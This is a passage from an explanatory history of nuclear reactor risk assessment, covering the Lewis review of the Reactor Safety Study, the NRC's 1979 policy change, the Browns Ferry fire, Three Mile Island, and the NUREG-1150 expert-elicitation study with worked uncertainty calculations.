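| 30 | 8.5 | 1 in 2,400 | 24 years | 66% |

Widening the band from a factor of 5 to a factor of 30 makes the expected number of melts about five times larger, even though the central estimate stays the same. This is because, with the wider band, two-thirds of the expected number comes from the 5% of possibilities above the top of the band (last column). Those are the cases in which the analysts have missed something important, and about which they have the least evidence.

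Operating experience limits this effect. The largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a melt, which makes the very highest rates unlikely. If an analyst weights each possible rate by its chance of producing that record, the mean for the factor of 30 falls from 8.5 to a little under four times the original median, or one melt in about 55 years with 100 reactors. That is still more than twice the rate that the study's own band implies, which is one melt in 124 years. The higher rate could justify safety improvements that would be poor value at the lower one.

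### A study that outsiders could not check

The full study was nearly a foot thick, with no index and no continuous page numbering. Readers trying to follow a calculation had to go from the Main Report to one appendix and then another, and often never found the end of it. Some thirty pages on common-cause failures appeared twice, word for word, and another appendix referred readers to both copies with no note that they were the same. Lewis and colleagues regarded the difficulty of following the study as a major failing, because other specialists could trust the results only if they could reproduce them.

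They also thought the team had evaded some valid criticism. Several commenters had asked it to label the deaths in the summary's charts as "early" deaths, and it had not. To defend its fault trees, the team had published a chart of 50 cases in which the predicted failure rates were within a factor of four of the observed ones. It did not mention that these cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single component with a known record. Such cases hardly test whether a fault tree can predict the failure of a complicated safety system.

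In another example, the team had assured commenters that groundwater would carry radioactive strontium from a melted core to a fairly small river at well below the permitted concentration. The reviewers used the study's own numbers and calculated a concentration ten times the limit then in force. One company's analyst told the reviewers that his firm had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version.

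The reviewers put only part of the blame on the team. Outsiders had too little time between the draft and the final version, and many of the people competent to judge the work had jobs in the nuclear industry and surely felt some inhibitions. Much of the peer comment was argument about whether the country should have nuclear power, which the study had invited by presenting its results as though they showed that the risk was acceptable. Some of the NRC's staff had developed what the reviewers called a "siege mentality" and no longer separated good criticism from bad. The reviewers recommended separating technical review from social commentary at the start, allowing enough time for the technical review, and keeping the supporting documents available to responsible reviewers.

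The Lewis reviewers saw the Executive Summary, which compared reactor accidents with everyday risks, as a different kind of document from the study. A summary normally serves busy decision-makers, but this one addressed the public in a soothing tone. The reviewers thought the NRC should have published any such comparison separately.

The Union of Concerned Scientists went further and accused the team of dishonesty. It had obtained memos in which a team member, E. Gilbert, set out two ways to treat quality control in reactor construction. The team could look only for evidence that quality control worked, or it could examine the faults that government inspectors had found. Gilbert preferred to examine the faults, but the final study left out a long section on the subject. The reviewers rejected the accusation because the memos recommended the honest course, but they found it hard to understand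 how the team had seriously considered the other one. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of their report.

### What the NRC withdrew

The commissioners then had to decide what to say in public. An unofficial transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978), records their meeting on December 14. The staff had drafted a statement that agreed with the reviewers in general terms. Commissioner John Ahearne found sentences in it that criticised how officials had described the Executive Summary, but none that criticised the summary itself. A staff member named Bunch replied that the study group, not the agency, had written the summary. Ahearne asked whether he was sure that none of the authors had worked for the agency. One of them, Levine, had worked there and was at the meeting.

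The staff could not agree on what the reviewers had meant. Bunch said people tended to read their own views into the report. The hardest question was whether anyone could still use the study's numbers to compare accidents. The reviewers had written that the study had successfully identified the relative importance of different kinds of accident, but Lewis had since told the commissioners he was moving away from that position. He said he did not see how anyone could rank one accident sequence against another if its error band was a factor of 100.

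The log-normal arithmetic supports him. Suppose sequence A has a median frequency ten times that of sequence B, with an error factor of 5 for A and 100 for B. Judged by medians, A is ten times as important. But A's mean is 1.6 times its median, while B's is about 50 times its median, so judged by means, B is roughly three times as important. Relative comparisons are safer when both sides share the same errors. If two designs use the same pumps, a wrong pump failure rate moves both estimates in the same direction, and much of the error cancels when they are compared.

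Hendrie argued that the group's agreed text should outweigh personal remarks by Lewis, its chairman. Commissioner Peter Bradford answered that the other members had been sitting beside Lewis when he made them, and that only Kouts had expressed doubt.

The policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress on January 18, 1979, was much blunter about the Executive Summary than the staff's draft. In it, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said it no longer regarded the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. In the same statement, the NRC still supported wider use of the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment, in its decisions.

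Instructions to the staff, issued with the statement, turned this into rules:

| Use of the study or its methods | Rule for NRC staff from January 1979 |
|---|---|
| Comparing the overall risk of reactors with other risks | Only with a warning about the wide uncertainty and about how hard it is to trust estimates far below what experience can confirm |
| Ranking accident sequences by importance | Allowed where the cases are similar enough for the comparison to survive poor data |
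| Estimating the absolute failure probability of a subsystem | Barred unless the data are adequate and analysts can either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious estimate |
| Using the study's event probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision | Barred |
| Using those probabilities to compare alternative designs or requirements | Allowed if the staff explicitly consider the reviewers' criticisms |
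| Using the study's consequence model to license a particular site | Barred as a basis for decisions until analysts had refined and tested the model; allowed as a secondary aid for relative comparisons |

The staff also had to send the Lewis report and the policy statement to everyone known to have received the study, and to attach both documents to any copy of the study or its summary they sent out in future. The commissioners gave the staff until June 30, 1979, to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment, and asked for a review of how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study.

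A first survey suggested that the damage to those decisions was small. The NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979), not to be confused with the physicist, sent it to a licensing appeal board in March. Harold Denton, who directed reactor regulation, had found many documents that mentioned the study but only three matters that the staff needed to reconsider: a proposed breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, the safety target for failures to shut down, and the reliability of direct-current power supplies. The NRC's correspondence about the study was a bigger problem, because most of it had not properly explained how uncertain the results were. The staff were surveying their own conduct, and at least one employee disagreed with the survey, arguing that reliance on the study had contributed to faulty decisions.

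### How the industry, the critics and the staff took it

In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which the consultancy Science Applications prepared, the electricity industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) agreed with Lewis and colleagues on most points but argued that the study had probably overstated the risk, most likely by a factor of 12. EPRI calculated that if the study had instead understated the risk, it had done so by a factor of less than four.

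EPRI, which utilities fund, had an obvious interest in a lower number. The study may still have overstated the risk, since the AEC's own regulators had also thought its core melt estimate too high in 1974. EPRI's upper limit is harder to accept, because a single important accident sequence that nobody had thought of could push the true risk above it. EPRI also conceded the reviewers' main point, and more emphatically than they had made it, by concluding that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. EPRI's own best estimate was a twelfth of the study's figure and its upper limit was almost four times that figure, a nearly 50-fold difference.

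On television that January, each side interpreted the review in its own favor. Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that it had essentially demolished the industry's position that reactors were proven safe, and called for a re-examination of every operating reactor. John Taylor of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse said that the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement and would use the techniques more effectively. Harold Lewis disagreed with both. He thought nuclear power was no less safe than before, but that people were less sure how safe it was, and he did not think his report justified re-examining all the reactors.

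According to later accounts, many NRC staff members took the statement as a rejection of risk assessment as a whole and avoided the subject, although the commissioners had written the opposite. The instructions make this reaction easy to understand. Anyone who cited the study's probabilities now had to address a long list of criticisms explicitly, and if questions arose about the rules, an office director had to seek a committee's advice. An engineer could avoid all of this by leaving the probabilities out. The reviewers had not wanted staff to avoid the subject. They had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to the study's findings about small pipe breaks and human error.

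### Three years late

The review succeeded largely because its members held opposing views. Kouts had run reactor safety research for the government and von Hippel had attacked the study in print, so when both signed a finding that the error bands were far too narrow, neither the industry nor its opponents could easily dismiss it. Members who could not agree with a passage said so in a footnote, so the others did not have to weaken it. The group reported directly to the commissioners, not to the research office that Levine ran. It also had a year to work, and people on all sides gave it their time. Its main weakness was that none of the seven members specialized in human error, which matters a great deal to reactor risk. They admitted relying on other people's advice about it.

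The NRC could have addressed these problems before it published the study. Bunch told the commissioners that the review contained little new information, and he was partly right, because the AEC's regulatory staff had raised several of the same points in 1974.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript also records that the NRC arranged a last check before the study came out in October 1975. A handful of staff members had two weeks to read the study when it was already in proof. They did not see the Executive Summary or the details of the consequence model, and nothing they wrote went back to the study team. They concluded that the method was appropriate and correctly applied. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky recalled that the study's schedule was tied to a legislative deadline, when Congress was about to act on the Price-Anderson Act.

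By the time the Lewis group reported, the study had been in circulation for almost three years. The reviewers could no longer correct it, so the NRC could only attach their criticisms to it. They also had no better estimate to offer, so the agency had no figure for overall accident risk that it was willing to defend. Even the old Executive Summary was hard to withdraw from circulation. At the December meeting, Bradford read out an item from an internal report for the week ending December 1, 1978, nearly three months after the review. According to the item, the NRC had supplied a copy of the summary to someone who asked for the Atomic Energy Commission's reports on reactor safety. The staff promised to find out whether the NRC had sent the Lewis report as well.

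## What the study missed and what it foresaw: the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island

In March 1975, between the draft and final versions of the Reactor Safety Study, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The study team had not estimated the risk from such a fire. In March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC stopped relying on the study's figure for overall risk, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident involved a small leak and human error, both of which the team had ranked among the main dangers.

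### A fire in the cable room

On March 22, 1975, two electricians at Browns Ferry were sealing air leaks in the room where the control cables for two reactors came together. They pushed strips of foam rubber into the gaps and used a candle to check for remaining leaks. The foam caught fire. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on a history of reactor risk analysis, quotes an account by the anti-nuclear group Friends of the Earth. According to that account, workers fought the fire for 15 minutes before raising the alarm, and then nobody could remember the right telephone number.

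The cable room was directly below the control room that the two reactors shared. The fire burned the power and control cables of safety systems and their backups. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, it disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. The rules required builders to keep the cables of duplicate systems apart, so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both. Lewis and colleagues noted that the plant had violated these rules. An analyst who drew a fault tree from the plant's specifications would therefore have treated the duplicate systems as separate, even though one fire could disable both.

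A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and operators have to replace the cooling water that boils away. They also have to keep the pressure low, because many pumps cannot push water into a reactor at high pressure. Browns Ferry had eleven relief valves for this purpose. Seven failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. That left only one source of water, a pump that normally served the control rods. It was too small to make up the losses for long, but workers repaired the valves in time.

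The reviewers called the Browns Ferry fire the most serious accident yet at an American commercial reactor of the standard type. Human error started the fire, and the staff made it worse by not using water early on, but they saved the reactor by improvising. Improvisation like this is hard to include in an event tree, which has no branch for a repair that nobody has planned. The reviewers doubted that anyone could quantify the ability to improvise.

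### Adding the fire to the estimate

Fires fit poorly into event trees, which usually branch in two, because fires vary in size and in how soon people put them out. The team had also looked for common causes mainly within the accident sequences it had already judged likely enough to matter. But a fire can disable several systems at once, making a sequence that the team had discarded likely.

In its replies to comments on the draft, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission team acknowledged that it had considered large electrical fires but had not calculated their risk. It added a calculation to the final version and concluded that fires did not significantly change the results. The team estimated a one in 300 chance that the Browns Ferry fire would have melted a core.

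A rough calculation shows how much depended on that figure. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, with one such fire. The contribution of fires to the core melt frequency is then about

1/300 per reactor-year × 1/300 = 1/90,000 per reactor-year

which is a little over a fifth of the study's total of one in 20,000. But if the chance of a melt during the fire had been one in 67, fires alone would have doubled the total. If it had been one in ten, they would have contributed nearly seven times as much as everything else in the study.

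The team had very little evidence with which to choose between these figures. For example, it wanted to know how likely it was that the last four relief valves would have failed earlier, when the core was boiling off water faster. It assumed that the valves had a constant chance of failing in each minute, and it took the one observed failure time as the average. The chance of a failure before time t is then

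P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

where T is the average. With both t and T at five and a half hours, the answer is 63%. It would also have been 63% if the valves had failed after five minutes or five days, because t and T are the same number in every case.

The valves had failed because they ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and the operators had used up the air by opening them repeatedly. The size of the tank and the rate of use therefore largely determined when they would fail. The reviewers pointed out that, by the team's reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a fair chance (about one in seven) of going 500 miles on the next one. The team made a similar assumption about repairs, which implied a substantial chance of very quick ones, although every repair takes some minimum time. The valve assumption probably made the fire look more dangerous than it was, and the repair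 assumption made it look less dangerous, so these errors don't show whether the estimate of one in 300 was too high or too low.

Lewis and colleagues refused to choose between the team's figure and its critics' figures. They thought people had spent too much effort arguing over whether the fire was a "near miss". A meteorite that lands a hundred yards from you can reasonably be called a near miss, because it could have landed anywhere nearby. But hundreds of cars pass within five feet of a driver on an ordinary street, and few of them are near misses, because their drivers are steering. To calculate what might have happened at Browns Ferry, an analyst has to know which events were due to chance, and the reviewers could identify only a few.

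They were also cautious about treating the fire as proof that the study was wrong. There are about 635 billion possible bridge hands, so every deal produces a very improbable one. Similarly, if a plant has many possible accidents, one may well happen even though each is very unlikely. This is a reasonable defence of an analyst who gave a scenario a low probability, but a much weaker one of an analyst who gave it no probability, and the draft of the study gave none for a large electrical fire.

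### How complete is complete enough

Lewis and colleagues asked whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to a reactor's overall risk. They considered an omission significant if including it would at least double that risk. They thought it too easy to object that no study can list every way a reactor might fail, because nobody had claimed otherwise.

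Accident sequences that an analyst considered and dismissed are easier to check than ones the analyst never thought of. The team had made rough estimates of the improbable sequences it discarded and reported that they added up to little. The reviewers had no reason to doubt this but had not verified it. They were less satisfied with the treatment of earthquakes, which the team had judged unimportant. The team assumed that a melt would require at least two safety systems to fail, then miscounted the possible pairs. It also estimated the chance of a joint failure with the same square-root formula that the reviewers had condemned in the control rod calculation. Hsieh and Okrent, at the University of California, had allowed for errors in design and construction and found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The reviewers wanted the NRC to settle the question.

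The group was divided over accident sequences that nobody had thought of. Operating experience reassured some members. Since the study came out, nobody had discovered a new sequence that would double or triple its estimate. If the study had missed important sequences, the early stages of some should have started to appear at working plants, and none had, except possibly at Browns Ferry. These members concluded that unknown sequences might add a small amount to the estimated risk, or multiply it by a small factor, but would not multiply it by ten or more.

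This argument's strength depends on how often accidents stop short of a melt. Suppose that unknown sequences cause one melt every 2,000 reactor-years, ten times the study's estimate for all causes. The table shows what 300 reactor-years of experience would then reveal.

| Serious incidents for each melt | Expected number of incidents in 300 reactor-years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every incident ends in a melt) | 0.15 | 86% |
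| 10 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 100 | 15 | About one in 3 million |

If a meltdown requires several independent failures, there will usually be many warnings first. With three failures that each have a one-in-100 chance, a plant's staff will on average see the first failure 10,000 times, and the first two together 100 times, for every meltdown. A long record without such warnings is then strong evidence that a meltdown is unlikely. But a common cause can produce all the failures at once, and then there may be no warnings. The argument is therefore weakest for common-cause accidents, which the study had handled worst, and it also assumes that somebody would recognise a warning.

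Frank von Hippel, less confident than the others, questioned in a footnote whether anyone could apply the method to a system as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that the total risk was well below the limit set by experience. In 1978 that limit was still loose, because 300 reactor-years without a meltdown did little to rule out rates below one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and only the analysts' list of accident sequences supported the difference. If the list omitted a thousand sequences, each with a frequency of one in 2 million per reactor-year, the total would be more than ten times the study's estimate, although the plants would probably never experience any particular one of them.

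Von Hippel did not think the method could establish the study's low total with much confidence, though the total could still be that low. The other members' argument is good evidence that the study did not omit large risks from gradual failures. But I would give it less weight than they did when it comes to fires and earthquakes, where several safeguards can fail within minutes.

The reviewers also suggested a way to act without settling the argument. Most events that can disable many systems at once are familiar: fires, earthquakes, floods and tsunamis, storms, explosions, large electrical failures, human error and acts of violence. If engineers protect a plant against each of these and can put a limit on the damage, the completeness of the event trees matters much less. The NRC took a similar approach to fire. *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, a paper by the anti-nuclear group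 NIRS, recounts how the agency wrote a detailed fire code for reactors after Browns Ferry. But a plant can still have too little protection against a known hazard, as Fukushima did against the 2011 tsunami.

### Sabotage and war

Lewis and colleagues approved of the team's decision to leave sabotage out of its risk calculation, because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. The team did discuss the damage a saboteur could do. Citing other analyses, it argued that heavy shielding, thick-walled pipes and automatic shutdown make a plant hard to sabotage, and that the worst sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accident. The reviewers still considered sabotage an important issue, but added that a saboteur could cause a shutdown and an expensive repair much more easily than a meltdown.

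This gave the NRC a limit on the consequences without a probability. Such a limit can help with emergency planning and the design of defences, but the figure of one in 20,000 still covers only accidents. Multiplying failure probabilities would also be misleading for sabotage. Two pumps may each fail by chance once in 100 attempts, but someone who wants to melt the core will try to disable both.

The reviewers treated war similarly. In a nuclear war, the weapons would do far more harm than damaged reactors. Conventional war was a more practical concern, because nobody could rule it out in much of the world and damaged reactors could add substantially to the danger. The reviewers thought plants in those regions might need different designs and sites, which event-tree and fault-tree studies could help to choose. Engineers can work out what would happen at a bombed plant without first estimating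 the chance of war.

### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators trusted the light and overlooked other signs of trouble, so the leak continued for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found that the plant's emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not explain that the reactor would keep losing coolant until somebody closed a second valve.

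Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the importance the study gave to small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances in normal operation, such as the loss of a pump). The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island similarly found that the NRC's licensing reviews had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks and how likely they were.

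That emphasis came from an older approach to safety. Engineers designed a plant to withstand the worst accident they considered believable and assumed it would then withstand lesser accidents too. But the outcome of a small leak can depend much more on what operators notice and do, and a stronger emergency cooling system helps little if they misread the situation. The NRC's licensing routine also made it easy to put problems off. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, once the agency had labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, it could license a plant without solving it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed eight investigations and reported in *Three Mile Island* that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

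The study team deserves limited credit for its ranking. Small leaks, transients and human error are broad categories that cover many possible accidents, and Three Mile Island was not one of the two plants the team had analysed. But the ranking disagreed with the NRC's priorities, and the accident supported the ranking. Nobody can know whether the agency would have prevented the accident by following the ranking, but a serious review of small leaks would have given it reason to examine the misleading light and the incomplete procedure.

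The accident fit less well with the study's estimate of total core melt frequency. Even if commercial reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then, a frequency of one in 20,000 per reactor-year would give only about a 2.5% chance of a melt in that time. At the top of the study's error band, one in 4,000, the chance would be about 12%. A single accident cannot establish a rate, but this one fits better with the reviewers' view that the band was too narrow.

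Operators' behaviour was as hard to predict as the reviewers had feared. The reviewers had thought that the study gave operators too little credit, but also suspected that it overlooked some accidents in which human error mattered. Browns Ferry supported the first criticism, and Three Mile Island showed how badly things could go when operators held a mistaken belief. In June 1985, operators both made errors and helped to correct a failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was a near-twin of those at Three Mile Island. Astral Codex Ten describes twelve equipment malfunctions, several operator errors and another relief valve that stuck open. Two operators ran down to locked rooms in the basement and got the pumps working again by hand.

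### What a ranking can and cannot do

A ranking can be useful even when the total is unreliable, because missing one scenario does not make the known ones less dangerous. Suppose a study estimates 50 core melts per million reactor-years, 20 of them from small leaks, and a new procedure would prevent half of those 20. Later, analysts discover other causes that add 450 melts per million reactor-years. Small leaks now account for 4% of the total instead of 40%, but the procedure would still prevent ten melts per million reactor-years, so the discovery does not change whether it is worth its cost.

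The Reactor Safety Study had already led to one such improvement. A problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to the estimated chance of a melt in the pressurised water reactor. Lewis and colleagues reported that the owners of reactors with this problem had dealt with it by 1978. The owners could see that the valves were a weak point without knowing the total risk. The reviewers recommended using event trees and fault trees in this way even where data were poor, provided that analysts stated the limits of their knowledge and did not feel pressed to quantify what they could not.

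After Three Mile Island, the official investigators called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 Nunzio Palladino, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was describing it as important for licensing reviews and for setting research and inspection priorities. In its short history of the study, the NRC argues that the method did better once people stopped using it to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

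This defence of rankings has limits. In the invented case, the procedure is worth having only if the figure of 20 is roughly right, so at least that part of the estimate has to be reliable. The ranking also cannot show that small leaks should come first, because an undiscovered cause might be much larger and cheaper to fix. Before March 1975, an NRC official who followed the study's draft would sensibly have worked on small leaks and human error, but would have found no estimate suggesting that cable fires needed the same attention. A regulator deciding whether reactors are safe enough to build near a city needs the total, including the scenarios that nobody has listed.

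## NUREG-1150: five reactors, expert panels and a report redrafted after review

After the accident at Three Mile Island, several people independently noticed that far less radioactive material had escaped than the Reactor Safety Study had led them to expect. They told the NRC, which started a project to recalculate such releases and then decided to re-estimate the whole risk at several different plants. This history comes from the report of an outside review committee led by Herbert Kouts, one of the seven Lewis reviewers. Taylor (1990) passed the report on to the NRC's commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*.

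The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, better known as NUREG-1150, summarises the new study. The agency wanted to update the 1975 estimates and properly calculate their uncertainty, which critics had complained about most. It also wanted to learn what to look for at other plants. In 1988 it had asked the owner of every licensed plant to search for weak points, and nearly all planned to use PRA. Utilities had already sponsored their own studies at Zion, near Chicago, and Indian Point, near New York.

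### Five plants and their analysts

| Plant | Nearest city | Reactor type | Containment building | Causes of accidents studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry 1 | Williamsburg, Virginia | Pressurised water | Kept below atmospheric pressure | Internal faults, fires, earthquakes |
| Zion 1 | Chicago, Illinois | Pressurised water | Large and dry | Internal faults |
| Sequoyah 1 | Chattanooga, Tennessee | Pressurised water | Ice condenser | Internal faults |
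| Peach Bottom 2 | Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Boiling water | Mark I | Internal faults, fires, earthquakes |
| Grand Gulf 1 | Vicksburg, Mississippi | Boiling water | Mark III | Internal faults |

The 1975 study had covered two of the five plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. The other three added variety, mainly in the design of the containment, the building meant to hold the radioactivity in. But the NRC did not claim the five represented the whole industry, because small differences in design and operation can change a plant's risk substantially.

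Sandia National Laboratories had the main responsibility and did the most work. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory estimated Zion's core damage frequency by updating a study that the plant's owner had finished in 1981, and Brookhaven analysed what would happen at Zion after the core was damaged. Battelle, a research institute in Ohio, calculated radioactive releases. The NRC's research office commissioned all this work. Unlike in 1975, organisations outside the agency did the analysis, but NRC staff still wrote most of the summary report, which was the part most people would read.

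### The first draft and its critics

The NRC published a first draft in February 1987 and received 55 sets of comments, totalling about 800 pages. Three groups also reviewed it. Kouts led a panel that reviewed the method for estimating uncertainty. William Kastenberg, of the University of California, Los Angeles, led the most complete review, and Leo LeSage, of Argonne National Laboratory, led one for the American Nuclear Society, a professional body. All three groups found defects in the method.

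Many critics objected to how the analysts had used expert opinion. The first draft relied on it heavily, but without a formal procedure or professional guidance. The NRC had tried to avoid the false precision of 1975 by publishing ranges without the means, medians or shapes of the distributions. Reviewers also thought this overcorrected, because it withheld results the analysts had already calculated.

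The NRC had the study redone with new panels, better data and new calculations, and published a second draft in June 1989. One of the main conclusions had changed. In the first draft, the greatest danger at the pressurised water reactors was early containment failure, caused by molten fuel spraying into the building and heating its air, or by burning hydrogen. In the second, the greatest danger at Surry and Sequoyah was an accident that bypassed the containment, such as through a broken pipe leading outside. The analysts now thought that the reactor would probably lose pressure before the fuel melted through its vessel, that molten fuel would raise the pressure in the building less than they had first estimated, and that the building was stronger.

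This revision came largely from new calculations and judgements about the same physical processes. The American Nuclear Society's committee considered the first draft obsolete. The NRC agreed and told people to stop using it. A plant owner who had acted on the 1987 ranking would have spent money on what the 1989 draft treated as a lesser problem.

### Twenty-eight questions

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgements into probabilities with stated uncertainty. The analysts began by listing quantities that were very uncertain, mattered a lot to the risk and had no widely accepted data. The expert panels could add or drop questions. The final list had 28: six about the events that lead to core damage, 14 about the melting core and the strain on the containment, and eight about the escape of radioactive material. Most questions therefore concerned the later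 stages of an accident, for which there were few records. The project's own staff assigned distributions to many less important quantities without the full procedure.

The seven panels had three to ten members each. The NRC's acknowledgements name 52 people, one of whom served twice. The organisers chose them for their published work and tried to balance industry, government and universities. Ten of the 52 worked at Sandia, which was running the study, and five at universities. One member, Joseph Murphy, was also one of the project's three managers at the NRC. The Kouts committee thought the new panels better than the old ones but still unbalanced, with too many analysts and too few engineers with practical experience.

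Specialists in decision analysis then trained the experts to express what they knew as probabilities. The specialists warned them about overconfidence, which is common in such estimates, and gave them practice questions from almanacs so they could check their answers.

Researchers and plant representatives presented the evidence at a first meeting, which often took several days. Each expert also received a written description of the questions, with suggestions for breaking them into smaller parts. The experts then had one to four months to read, run calculations and consult other people. At a second meeting, they explained their methods to each other but did not discuss their answers, because people tend to adjust their judgements to fit in with a group.

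Each expert gave those answers in private, usually to one interviewer trained in elicitation and another who knew the technical subject. The interviewers recorded the reasons along with the numbers, and the expert later checked the written record. Finally, the analysts averaged the answers, giving each expert equal weight. If expert i thinks there is a probability Fᵢ(x) that the true value is no higher than x, the panel's probability is

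F(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n

The analysts chose equal weights because many earlier studies had found that this simple method performed best.

### Would the steel shell melt?

One question was whether molten fuel at Peach Bottom, if it broke out of the reactor vessel and spread across the floor, would melt through the containment's steel shell. This would release radioactivity early, and accidents of this kind accounted for about 90% of the early and late deaths that the study calculated for the plant.

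The panel on molten fuel had six members. Their answers hardly depended on the details of the accident: some thought the shell would almost always fail, and others thought it would almost never fail. Suppose, for illustration, that three experts had put the chance at 95% and three at 5%. The average is 50%, which none of them believed. If one of the first three had been unavailable and a sceptic had taken the place, the average would have been

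(2 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.05) / 6 = 0.35

or 35%. The table shows how this affects the calculated deaths, if the 50% estimate corresponds to 100 deaths, of which 90 come from shell failure.

| Panel | Average chance that the shell fails | Deaths from shell failure | Deaths from other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six who expect failure | 95% | 171 | 10 | 181 |
| Three of each | 50% | 90 | 10 | 100 |
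| Two who expect failure, four sceptics | 35% | 63 | 10 | 73 |
| Six sceptics | 5% | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Replacing one expert lowers the total by about a quarter, and the two extreme panels differ by a factor of more than nine. The full distribution is more informative than the average because its two separate peaks show that the experts disagreed. The Kouts committee wanted better evidence on the question.

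A single expert had as much influence on the earthquake estimates. The NRC used two sets of estimates of how often strong shaking would occur at each site, one from Lawrence Livermore and one from the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute. Livermore had asked five seismologists to assign weights to eight models of how shaking weakens with distance. Four gave one of the models no weight, but the fifth, who had invented it, gave it all the weight, so it counted for 20% of the average. The Kouts committee identified this as the main reason Livermore's estimates were consistently higher than the institute's.

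The gap was widest for the means. If the disputed model predicts strong shaking ten times as often as the others do, a 20% weight raises the mean to 2.8 times the others' figure (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) but hardly moves the median. The fifth seismologist may have been right, but when there are only five experts, any one can raise the mean severalfold, so the estimate depends heavily on which experts are chosen.

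### From judgements to a distribution of risk

The analysts then carried all these distributions through the calculation by repeated random sampling, as the 1975 team had done, but with a more efficient method called Latin hypercube sampling. For 100 runs of the model, the computer cuts each distribution into 100 slices of equal probability, takes one value from each slice, and combines the values for different quantities at random. Ordinary random sampling would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing a distribution's top slice, where the worst cases are, in all 100 runs.

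Detailed simulations of an accident took too much computing to run thousands of times, so the analysts ran perhaps ten or twenty for each plant, fitted much simpler equations to the results, and used those equations for the remaining cases. For Peach Bottom they calculated 13,895 possible releases of radioactivity, sorted them into 54 groups, and calculated the harm once for each group. Tests suggested that the simple equations added little error compared with the other uncertainties.

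More seriously, the error bands for deaths left out uncertainty about the health effects of radiation and about how people would behave. The main calculation assumed that 99.5% of people living within ten miles of a plant would evacuate. The NRC said its schedule had left no time to analyse these uncertainties, and the Kouts committee cited later work suggesting they could be large.

The second draft gave the mean, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, and usually the whole distribution as well. Readers needed all of these because some of the means were higher than the 95th percentile. Such a mean can be correct. For example, if a quantity has a 96% chance of being 1 and a 4% chance of being 1,000, its 95th percentile is 1 and its mean is about 41.

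### What the new numbers showed

The Kouts committee compared the core damage estimates for the two plants in both studies. The comparison covers only internal faults, such as equipment failures and operator errors, because the 1975 figures did not properly include fires and earthquakes. The upper values below are 95th percentiles, calculated from the committee's ratios.

| Core damage accidents per million reactor-years | 1975 median | 1975 upper value | NUREG-1150 median | NUREG-1150 upper value |
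|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 60 | 350 | 23 | 130 |
| Peach Bottom | 29 | 130 | 1.9 | 13 |

The median fell by a factor of 2.6 at Surry and 15 at Peach Bottom. Both plants had changed since 1975, so the 1975 estimates were not necessarily too high by those factors. Surry's owner had connected the emergency pumps and water tanks of its two reactors, so that each reactor could use the other's. At Peach Bottom, failure to shut down and failure to remove heat over a long period had made up 96% of the 1975 estimate, and the owner had since modified the plant to deal with both. Better calculations also lowered the estimate for failures to shut down.

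The error bands hardly changed. At Surry the upper value was 5.8 times the median in 1975 and 5.6 times in NUREG-1150, and at Peach Bottom the ratio rose from 4.5 to 6.8. This is surprising because the Lewis reviewers had been certain the old bands were too narrow. One reason is that the core damage estimates depended mostly on equipment records and much less on the expert panels. The bands also still left out everything the analysts had not modelled.

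A comparison limited to internal faults can miss much of the risk. In the NRC's illustrative figures for Surry, the mean core damage frequency per million reactor-years was 41 for internal faults, 11 for fires and, using Livermore's estimates, 190 for earthquakes. On those estimates, earthquakes made up nearly four-fifths of the total, although the 1975 team had judged them unimportant. Much of the earthquake figure may come from the one dissenting seismologist. The NRC considered both sets of earthquake estimates sound and published results for each.

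The 1975 study had assumed that the containment would fail in every core melt, but NUREG-1150 estimated that it would stay intact in about 80% of core damage accidents at Surry and 26% at Peach Bottom. Only 8% of core damage accidents at Surry were expected to bypass the containment, but those accidents dominated the risk to the public.

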